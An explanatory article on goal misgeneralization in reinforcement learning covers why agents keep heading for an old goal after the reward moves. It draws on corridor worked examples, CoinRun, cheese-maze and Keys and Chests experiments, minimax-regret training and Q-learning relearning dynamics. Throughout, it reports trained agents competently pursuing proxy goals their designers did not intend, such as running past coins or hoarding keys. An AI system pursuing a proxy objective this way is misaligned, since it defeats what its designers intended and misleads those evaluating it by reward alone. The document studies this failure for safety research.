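# Why reinforcement-learning agents keep pursuing an old goal after it is moved, and how to test whether they have learned the new one

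## What does it mean for an agent to have a goal, and for the goal to be moved?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. The agent may control a robot arm, a video game character or a dot in a simulated maze. A designer decides which outcomes earn reward, and training adjusts the agent (in deep reinforcement learning, the weights of a neural network) until it reaches them reliably. An agent trained to reach one place often keeps heading there after the designer has moved the reward, sometimes through a long stretch of further training. We need to define what "goal" means for such a program before we can explain this behavior or tell whether the agent has learned the new goal.

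### A corridor of eleven cells

As an example, an agent moves along a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 10, with a wall at each end. It starts in cell 5 and can step left or right; a step into a wall leaves it where it is. Entering the goal, cell 10, gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. An episode, or one run from the start, ends when the agent enters the goal or after 50 steps.

The agent's state is the situation it is in, here the number of its cell. It observes that number and nothing else, except in variants that add something. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to its next action. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, in which a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

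$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that walks straight from cell 5 to cell 10 collects its reward on the fifth step, for a return of $0.9^4 = 0.656$. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there, and the value of an action is the return it can expect from taking that action. In cell 5, stepping right has a value of 0.656. Stepping left has a value of $0.9^6 = 0.531$, because the agent then has to turn round and reaches cell 10 on the seventh step.

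Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, uses a smaller corridor of this sort to show what the discount does. At $\gamma = 0$, only the last step before the goal has any value. At $\gamma = 1$, every action has the same value because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the agent can't use the values to choose a direction. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the short route is worth more than the long one.

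Now the designer moves the reward. Cell 0 becomes the goal, and cell 10 becomes an ordinary cell that gives no reward and no longer ends the episode. The table shows the value of each cell to an agent that acts as well as possible, before and after this change.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old goal (cell 10) | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | end |
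| New goal (cell 0) | end | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The walls, the effects of the two actions, and the value of the starting cell are unchanged, but the best action has flipped in each of cells 1 through 9.

Two families of training methods appear repeatedly in these experiments. One is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring.

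Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of value (the critic), and make an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic's estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used actor-critic method that limits how much a single update can change the policy.

### The reward belongs to the designer

The designer chooses the reward, but the trained agent may pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls the reward used in training the intended objective, and the reward the agent appears to be optimizing when one watches it act the behavioural objective. In the corridor, the intended objective was "enter cell 10". An agent that walks right from cell 5 satisfies it, even if its behaviour is best described as "go right" or "go to the far wall".

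The distinction between the reward an agent is trained on and the goal it pursues is easy to lose, because the field often treats reward and purpose as one. Murphy cites the "reward hypothesis" of the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximizing expected cumulative reward. This hypothesis is about how to write a purpose down, and it leaves open what a network will do after training on that reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that in PPO and similar methods, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, but nothing in that process requires the agent to represent reward or seek it. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects. Some theorems guarantee convergence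 to the best policy, but Turner replies that their conditions, such as trying every action over and over, do not hold for agents in the real world. Those conditions can hold in a corridor of eleven cells, which is a reason to take some care when applying its lessons to large networks.

*Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts most of this but objects to treating reward as only a shaping force. It separates target states, which the agent's actions aim at, from the success metric, which decides which target states the agent acquires. An agent that learns while it acts must choose between pursuing its present targets and exploring whether something else would bring more reward. The essay argues that one cannot explain this trade-off unless reward is, in some sense, what the process optimizes. The objection is reasonable for agents that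 are still learning. Once the weights stop changing, reward no longer influences behaviour, and only the target states remain. From here on, an agent's "goal" means a target state, the place or object that its behaviour is best described as heading for.

### Why one run is not enough

A description of that kind predicts what an agent will do in many situations. Saying that an agent's goal is cell 0 predicts where it will go from cell 3 and from cell 8, and what it will do if something pushes it off course. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use such predictions to calculate how likely it is that a system is an agent. They describe the system both as a device, by a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, and as an agent, by the function it optimizes. Each description assigns a probability to the path the system took, and Bayes' rule converts those probabilities into a degree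 of belief that the system is an agent.

Trained networks sometimes behave regularly enough to be described as having goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents with PPO to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then placed them in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairings of 24 objects. Training had not constrained the choice between most of these pairs. Brown and Young then fitted a single score per object for each agent, using only some of the pairs. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. They could not have done so if the agents had no stable preferences.

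Researchers disagree about how much this lets us conclude. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) holds that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that a single system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions Orseau and colleagues' assumption that agents can in principle be distinguished from non-agents. By contrast, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a result that behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal under certain conditions. The agent must be a perfect optimizer that generalizes perfectly, which no trained network is, and the observer must see everything and be able to design new environments at will.

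When a goal has been moved, the question is narrower. We can ask which of two candidate goals, cell 10 or cell 0, better predicts where the agent goes, without settling whether it "really" has goals. We still need to be able to design new environments, because behaviour can favour one candidate only if the two predict different things.

### Three ways to move a goal

"The goal moved and the agent did not follow" can describe quite different experiments.

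In a frozen evaluation, the designer moves the reward and runs the agent with its weights fixed, so the agent's behavior reflects what it learned before the move. The corridor agent observes only its own cell number and cannot detect the change, so we should expect it to keep walking to cell 10. The experiment is more informative when the agent can see the goal, such as a coin in a video game, and still goes past it. Langosco and colleagues ran most of their tests this way. They use the term goal misgeneralization for cases in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but competently pursues a goal the designer did not intend.

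In retraining, the designer moves the reward and keeps updating the same network. *Chaos-based reinforcement learning with TD3* (2024) trains an agent on a flat field to reach a circle at position (15, 10), then moves the circle to (5, 10) after a set number of steps. The old behaviour no longer earns a reward, so the agent has to explore again to find one it can learn from. Brown and Young did this on a larger scale, training agents for 3 million steps on one object and then training 96 of them for another 3 million on a second. If an agent keeps pursuing the old goal during retraining, we need to explain the learning process as well as the network that retraining started from.

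The goal can also be an input to the policy, alongside the state. The designer then changes the goal by changing the input, with no new training. *Floyd-Warshall Reinforcement Learning* (Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) compares this approach with relearning, using two Q-learners as baselines. One erased its value estimates at the start of every episode and rebuilt them from the reward it found, while the other kept its estimates and received the goal's location as part of its state. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a more demanding test, in which DeepMind researchers lengthened the episodes of 500 simple games and changed the goal input a third of the way through each. The agents had received only one goal per episode in training, but they scored almost exactly as well as agents that started fresh with the new goal. An agent that fails such a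 test has not learned to use the goal input, which is a different fault from having learned the wrong location.

### Persistence is not loss of skill

An agent can also fail to reach the new goal because it no longer reaches anything. Reward alone does not distinguish this from persistence, and the agent that still pursues the old goal can even score lower. If the old agent is frozen and put in the corridor with the reward at cell 0, it walks to cell 10 in five steps. What it does there is arbitrary, because training episodes ended on arrival and it never had to choose an action in that cell. It may push against the wall or shuttle between cells 9 and 10, but its policy in cell 9 is still "right", so it never gets back to cell 0 and scores zero in every episode. An agent that moves at random needs 80 steps on average to get from cell 5 to cell 0, well over the limit of 50, but it sometimes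 arrives in time. On average, it goes straight there in one episode out of 32, and it reaches cell 0 by longer routes in others. The random agent therefore outscores the one that reliably reaches the old goal, and only a record of where each agent went shows the difference.

Brown and Young ran 100 episodes for every pair of objects and recorded how often the agent reached each object first, and how often 200 steps passed without its reaching either. An agent that goes to the old object in most episodes is still pursuing the old goal, whereas one that mostly runs out of time has either lost its skill or never had any in mazes of that kind.

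Langosco and colleagues tested the distinction formally using the method of Orseau and colleagues. On a 20-by-20 grid, they generated several kinds of paths. Some took the shortest route to the old goal although the goal had moved. Others imitated a policy that had memorized a single path. When started somewhere new, this policy wandered at random for 50 steps unless it crossed the path it knew, which it then followed to the end. The paths to the old goal had a calculated probability of 0.9999 of coming from a goal-directed agent, the same as paths that went correctly to the new one. The paths imitating the memorized policy had a probability of 0.07. Because all the paths were scripted, the test checks the measure and provides no evidence about any trained network. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The test does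 show that the measure can distinguish heading competently for the wrong place from being lost.

### Two ways to arrive at cell 0

The policy that had memorized one path is an extreme form of a common kind of control, which control theory calls open-loop. Open-loop control plays out a fixed series of actions, while closed-loop control chooses each action from the current observation. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives the example of an open-loop planner that compares "enter, then left" with "enter, then right", while a closed-loop planner can consider "enter, then take whichever passage is open". The difference matters only when the same actions can lead to different places. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) compares the two kinds of agent in a grid world that pushed the agent in a random direction after every step. In the largest four-room layout, closed-loop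 agents could reliably reach about 46 different places and open-loop agents about 5.

When nothing in an environment is random, open-loop behaviour, which repeats a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what the agent observes, can look like mastery. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) studied a standard collection of Atari games in which each game always began in the same state and the same actions always had the same result. They tested an algorithm named the Brute, which repeats the best sequence of actions it has found so far and occasionally tries a random change. On Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known deep version of Q-learning. Memorizing failed on Freeway, where the Brute scored 1.1 points to DQN's 32.2, but a high score alone was not enough to tell whether an agent had memorized a sequence or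 learned to respond to the game.

The corridor has the same weakness. Suppose that after retraining, the agent walks from cell 5 to cell 0 in every episode and earns the full return of 0.656. It may have learned to go to cell 0. If it has a memory or a step counter, it may have learned only to step left five times. Or it may choose each action from its current cell, stepping left in cells 1 to 5 but still stepping right in cells 6 to 9, which it no longer visits, as it did before the reward moved. All three agents take the same five steps and earn the same return when they start in cell 5, so no number of episodes from that cell can show which one retraining produced. If they start in cell 8 instead, the first reaches cell 0 in eight steps, the second finishes its five steps in cell 3, and the third walks to cell 10.

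## Why does a trained agent head for the old place when its weights no longer change?

An agent can head for the old place even when it can see the new goal. This can happen in the corridor if the goal cell contains a coin and the agent has a second input that indicates which end the coin is at. During training, the coin is always in cell 10. A rule that walks towards the coin and a rule that walks right therefore take the same action in every cell, so they earn the same reward in every episode, and no update can favour one over the other. Researchers call such a problem underspecified, meaning that several policies fit the training equally well but would behave differently elsewhere.

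The network's inductive bias determines which solution the agent learns. This bias is the tendency of the network's design and training algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit just as well. The result can be arbitrary, as a very small policy shows. Suppose that in cell 5 the agent steps right with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = wc + b$, $c$ is the number that encodes the coin's position, and the weights $w$ and $b$ start at zero. Training raises $z$ to 5, where the agent steps right 99.3 per cent of the time. Each update changes $b$ by some amount and $w$ by $c$ times that amount, so $w$ ends up equal to $c$ times $b$. The weights are then frozen and the coin moves to cell 0.

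| Encoding of the coin | $c$ in training | $c$ after the move | $w$ | $b$ | Chance of stepping right after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for right, 0 for left | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| +1 for right, −1 for left | 1 | −1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Signed distance from cell 5 | 5 | −5 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 1% |

The rewards and the final behaviour in training are the same in all three rows. Only the numbers chosen for the coin determine whether the agent follows it.

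### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of this failure in deep reinforcement learning. They expected it to require training levels varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over to new levels, and a proxy, meaning another goal that coincides with the reward in training but not in the test. The agent is more likely to learn the proxy if it depends on simpler features or is achieved more often than the real goal.

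They used Procgen, a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. Except when varying the set-up, they trained each agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agents chose each action based on the current screen image and had no memory of earlier images.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

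An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a policy that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the coin was visible behind the agent, but the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

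Making the coin invisible to the same agent is a better control, because it holds skill constant. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization*, using a different training algorithm, and found that the agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar control, and their agents missed the visible coin less often than the baseline predicted. Some networks may therefore have a weak tendency to go towards the coin, but their tendency to go right is usually stronger.

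The same thing happened in a maze game. The agent, a mouse, learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to the corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. Agents trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But until the region was quite large, the agents still relied on location, even though going to the corner no longer reliably earned the reward.

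In another maze, the goal was a yellow line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on location to find it. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. It seemed to have learned to pursue the colour rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced much of this preference to which colour channel an agent happens to rely on. Shrinking the screen image for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time, so they corrected this, simplified the maze and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But a screen makes yellow by combining red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. When they offered a green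 line instead of a red one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although their training had differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. An agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for about half of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The rest is unexplained, and some agents were very unusual. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

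In the third game, Keys and Chests, the proxy is collecting keys, which is itself useful because the agent needs a key to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

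### The actor and the critic can learn different goals

Langosco and colleagues also compared the CoinRun agent's actor and critic. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's value estimate typically peaked just before it. The critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall, while the actor's behaviour fits the goal of moving right.

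A PPO agent's policy and critic can disagree because the agent uses the critic only during training, and in training nothing lay beyond the wall to reveal the difference. Inferring an agent's goal from its value estimates can therefore give the wrong answer.

### Why a visible penalty may change nothing

The CoinRun agent received no sign that anything was wrong, because its input did not include the reward. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that could observe the reward it had just received. It moved around a three-dimensional world with obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In some training episodes, a scripted partner visited the spheres in the correct order but disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and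 remember the order.

After training, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it and collected one penalty after another, scoring far below the 0 or 1 that acting at random would usually have earned. Nobody had designed the environment to produce this failure.

With the weights frozen, a penalty can influence the agent only as an observation, and it affects the next action only if the weights make use of it. Whenever this agent had a partner in training, the partner was right, so the agent never gained anything by leaving its partner after a penalty.

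Suppose the coin is hidden in the corridor and the agent observes its last reward. If the agent reaches cell 10 and gets nothing, it should turn round, which would bring it to cell 0 on step 15. This requires memory, because the correct move in cell 7 depends on whether the agent is on the way out or on the way back. If the coin is always in cell 10 during training, the agent never finds that cell empty, so it has no chance to learn to turn round. If the hidden coin were at a random end in each training episode, the agent could learn to search both ends, and it could then find a moved coin with its weights frozen.

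### Does the agent simply fail to recognize the coin?

One could argue that the CoinRun agent has not kept a wrong goal and merely fails to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. Langosco and colleagues raise this possibility themselves when they introduce the problem. Whether such a failure counts as goal misgeneralization may depend on the definition. Langosco and colleagues require goal-directed behaviour and low reward, although, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, they do not formally define "low". Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that it would do so after a little further tuning. A network that cannot detect a moved coin might not meet that condition.

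Evidence from inside the network partly supports the objection. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that its CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. An earlier account of the Procgen experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), gives more mixed evidence. Other researchers had found a feature in a CoinRun network that seemed to detect coins, and coins seemed to raise the network's value estimate. When jbkjr and Langosco analysed the same network on levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate, and coins appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. Jacob Hilton commented that the network had been trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the test had changed more than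 the coin's position.

The CoinRun network probably never learned to detect coins independently of their surroundings, which would explain why the agent fails when the coin is moved. If the network has no general representation of coins, the agent cannot have been pursuing them and failing to find them. It does, however, reach the end of the level competently. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal test of intention, which checks whether the agent would change its behaviour if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. An agent trained with the coin always at the end would not, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places does change course when a coin is put directly in front of it.

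The other cases are harder to explain as a failure to recognize the goal. The Keys and Chests agent opens chests, so it can recognize them, but it still collects keys it has no use for. In 2023, Turner and colleagues examined the inside of a maze-solving network and found parts that track the cheese.

Shah and colleagues give another example from a grid world with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it, and a shield destroys the next monster that touches it. They trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, then ran them for 200 steps. Once most of the monsters were gone, these agents kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes, even though they had never received a reward for picking up a shield. They still ate apples and could recognize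 both objects, but they had learned the wrong priority between them.

### Varying what the training held fixed

If training leaves the goal ambiguous, the natural remedy is to add levels that resolve the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random, and 2 per cent was enough to reduce the failures greatly. A reader commenting on jbkjr and Langosco's post put the reduction at about two thirds and noted that agents died or got stuck more often as the share increased. Shah and colleagues placed coins at random in the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and the agents then went for coins anywhere in the level. In the grid world, training on episodes of 100 steps instead of 25 solved the problem.

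Training on varied levels helps only if the goal's position is among the things that vary. The original CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every one. Shah and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty with the remedy, because a designer has to anticipate which of the many things that stay constant in training will change later.

### Training against the worst case

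Even when training includes levels that distinguish following the coin from going right, they may be too rare to change what the agent learns. Suppose that in 1 per cent of the corridor's training episodes the coin is visible and in cell 0. An agent that follows the coin then has an average return of 0.656, compared with 0.650 for one that always goes right. In practice, training stops near the best average, so a difference of less than 0.007 can easily go uncorrected.

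Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a different objective. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best expected return possible there and the return that the policy can expect:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

In the corridor, always going right has a regret of 0 when the coin is in cell 10 and 0.656 when it is in cell 0. Minimax training looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across levels. It can be thought of as a game in which an adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret and the agent trains on them. If the agent always went right, the adversary would put the coin in cell 0 every time, even if such episodes were originally rare. Regret works better here than low return because an adversary looking for low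 return could choose levels in which no policy can do well.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result about each objective. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is perfect for the proxy can lose more than some amount $C$ of the true return there. On all other levels, a policy that is perfect for the proxy is also perfect for the true goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

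If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training, yet pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true return. At worst, such a policy loses all the available return in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels, lowering its average return by at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem shows that training can accept this policy, but not how often it will.

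Every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return in deployment. A policy that observes which level it is in can act optimally in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so in any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment.

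Nobody needs to know the proxy in advance for the guarantee to hold, but the adversary must be able to choose any level the agent will meet in deployment, and the reward must be correct in those levels. The adversary must also find the highest regret, though the guarantee weakens only gradually if the adversary falls slightly short.

The policy must also be able to observe the level. If the coin in the corridor is hidden, an agent can do no better than choose at random which end to try first. Its return is then 0.656 half the time and $0.9^{14} = 0.229$ the other half, which averages 0.442, so its regret is 0.214 wherever the coin is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases by adding this unavoidable regret to the bound.

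They tested the idea in three grid worlds: a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, a maze where it was usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Training on a fixed mixture produced goal misgeneralization until the share reached about 10 per cent in the corner maze and Keys and Chests, and about 1 per cent in the dish maze.

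The minimax methods stored levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. In the corner maze, all these methods worked at a share of 1 per cent. ACCEL, the most flexible, also made random changes to the stored levels. When it could calculate regret exactly, it prevented misgeneralization in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested.

Exact regret can rarely be calculated, because that requires knowing the best possible return in each level. The practical version of ACCEL substituted the best return the agent had achieved in that level, which underestimates regret where the agent has never done well. In the distinguishing levels of Keys and Chests, chests are scarce and an agent is unlikely to do well by luck, so the adversary neglected these levels and ACCEL did worse than training on a fixed mixture. Researchers are still working on better estimates, for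 example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). The methods also failed when training contained no distinguishing levels, unless ACCEL's changes could create them.

If no such levels are available before deployment, the agent needs another source of information. Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Aligned AI, let an agent collect images from levels with moved coins, without any reward. Their proprietary algorithm derived two candidate goals from the images, and a human chose between them. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. Trinh and colleagues let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, it asked for help only after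 making mistakes.

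## Why does further training not redirect the agent at once?

With frozen weights, the corridor agent can never learn that the reward has moved. When training resumes, the agent walks to cell 10, receives nothing, and the training method adjusts its weights. But finding cell 10 empty doesn't show the agent where the reward is now. The usual methods are also slow to update what it learned about the other cells to reflect that the old reward is gone.

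### Neighbouring cells keep old values high

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the agent's estimate of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. When that action earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the Q-learning update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Each update moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ (the learning rate) of the way towards its target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Because the target contains another estimate, a wrong value in one cell can help keep the value in a neighbouring cell wrong.

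Suppose the corridor agent keeps its estimates in a table, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and has learned the old goal perfectly. In cell 9, the estimates are 1 for stepping right and 0.81 for stepping left. In cell 8, they are 0.9 and 0.729. The estimates for cell 10 are still zero because training episodes ended there. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate and turns back whenever it enters cell 10.

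After the goal moves to cell 0, the agent's first step into the empty cell 10 lowers its estimate for stepping right in cell 9 from 1 to 0.9. The second lowers it to 0.82 and the third to 0.75. That is less than 0.81, the estimate for stepping left, so the agent now turns left in cell 9. But the 0.81 is also left over from the old goal, because it is the discounted value of cell 8, which used to be two steps from the reward. In cell 8, the estimate for stepping right is still higher than the estimate for stepping left (0.9 against 0.729), so the agent goes back to cell 9.

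The agent now moves back and forth between the two cells. Neither contains a reward, but their estimates fall slowly because each update moves one outdated estimate towards the discounted value of the other. If both equal $v$, an update produces $0.9v + 0.1 \times 0.9v = 0.99v$, which lowers the estimate by only 1 per cent. In general, the estimate falls by a fraction $\alpha(1-\gamma)$, which would be 0.1 per cent with a discount of 0.99. The agent spends 26 steps going back and forth, tries cell 10 once more, and then goes back and forth again until it steps left from cell 8 on step 46. When the episode ends after 50 steps, it is in cell 7, still to the right of where it started.

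| Estimate | Before the move | After one episode |
|---|---|---|
| Right in cell 9 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Left in cell 9 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Right in cell 8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Left in cell 8 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Right in cell 7 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Right in cell 5 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The next episode starts in cell 5, where nothing has changed, and the agent walks right again.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) reports similar behaviour in a grid world with two rewarded places. At first, one place gave a reward of 4 and the other gave 2. The reward at the better place then dropped to 1, and the agents trained while confined to a small area around that place. To pass the test, an agent had to head for the other place from anywhere else in the grid.

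All but one of the agents learned a model of the environment, which predicts where each action leads and what reward it brings. One of these used its model to update only the value of the state it was in. In the test it mostly moved back and forth and usually got no reward. An almost identical agent updated the values of randomly chosen states instead, which spread the new information across the grid, and it adapted fully. The agent without a model kept walking to the old goal. It scored higher than the agent that moved back and forth because the old goal still gave a reward of 1.

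### The agent must find the new reward by chance

Falling values make the agent leave cell 10, but it can learn about the new goal only by entering cell 0. If it acts at random 10 per cent of the time, and half of its random steps go left, it steps left against its estimates with probability 0.05. The chance of five such steps in a row from cell 5 is $0.05^5$, about 3 in 10 million. Including routes with detours, the chance of reaching cell 0 is still only about 4 in 10 million, so an agent that kept its old estimates would need around 2.5 million episodes on average to find the reward once.

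The Q-learning agent avoids most of this wait because its estimates keep falling. Every cell it visits without reward becomes less attractive, so it gradually moves left and should reach cell 0 within dozens of episodes, even without random steps. The outdated values slow the agent down, but lowering them also acts as a crude search. This works in a corridor with 11 cells and a separate estimate for each action, but in a large environment the agent would have far more estimates to lower.

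Designers often make the problem worse by reducing exploration as training goes on, but they have a good reason to. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022), in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran thousands of training runs on simulated control tasks, varying the random noise added to the agent's actions. More noise generally took the agent to more states but often did not improve its performance, and reducing the noise during training generally gave better results. However, the tasks in these experiments never changed.

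*Intrinsically Motivated Acquisition of Modular Slow Features for Humanoids* (2017) describes a learner that chose which of several input signals to learn from. The experiment swapped the signals while the learner's exploration was decaying. The learner consistently found the new best policy if its share of random actions was still above a certain threshold at the time of the swap, but settled on the old policy if the share was below it.

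The distance between the old and new goals also matters, because the old behaviour may take the agent past the new one. If the corridor's goal moves from cell 10 to cell 8, the old policy still leads the agent to it. If the goal moves to cell 4, the agent must take one step against its old policy to reach it, and if it moves to cell 0, the agent must take five.

Kumar, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A nonlinear hidden layer enables actor-critic agents to learn multiple paired association*, measured how the distance a reward moves affects relearning in a simulated square arena. Their actor-critic agents used learning rules meant to be biologically plausible. After 42 trials with the reward in one corner, it moved one to six steps of 0.28 metres along the diagonal. The agents reached a given level of performance sooner when the new location was closer to the old one. After moves of up to three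 steps, they eventually did at least as well as they had with the original reward, but after larger moves they were still doing worse following the same amount of training.

A new goal can also look like the old one. When Brown and Young switched their maze agents to a second object, reward often fell and then recovered rapidly. For some pairs of objects it did not fall at all, because the new object had a feature that the agents had already learned to pursue in the first stage. Relearning is therefore not always slow, and it is most likely to be slow when the old behaviour rarely leads to the new reward.

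### A confident policy barely responds

Actor-critic methods such as PPO explore by sampling actions from the policy itself. Once the policy gives one action nearly all the probability in each state, the agent hardly explores. If the agent in the corridor steps right with probability 0.99, it will begin an episode with five left steps about once in ten billion episodes.

Certainty also weakens the update. As in the small policy with the coin, let the probability of stepping right be $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the network's output. If the two actions have values $q_R$ and $q_L$, the agent can expect a return of $p\,q_R + (1-p)\,q_L$. Policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, change $z$ in the direction that increases this return, in proportion to the gradient

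$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,(q_R - q_L)$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, about 25 times smaller. The difference in values matters too. While the agent practically never reaches cell 0, both actions have a value close to zero, so there is nothing to reinforce.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, separated the effect of the weak update from that of the lack of exploration. In their example, a player tries to match an opponent's choice of heads or tails. After every round the player learns what each choice would have earned, so it does not need to explore. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. A policy-gradient player was slow to switch to tails because its method multiplies the update for each action by that action's current probability.

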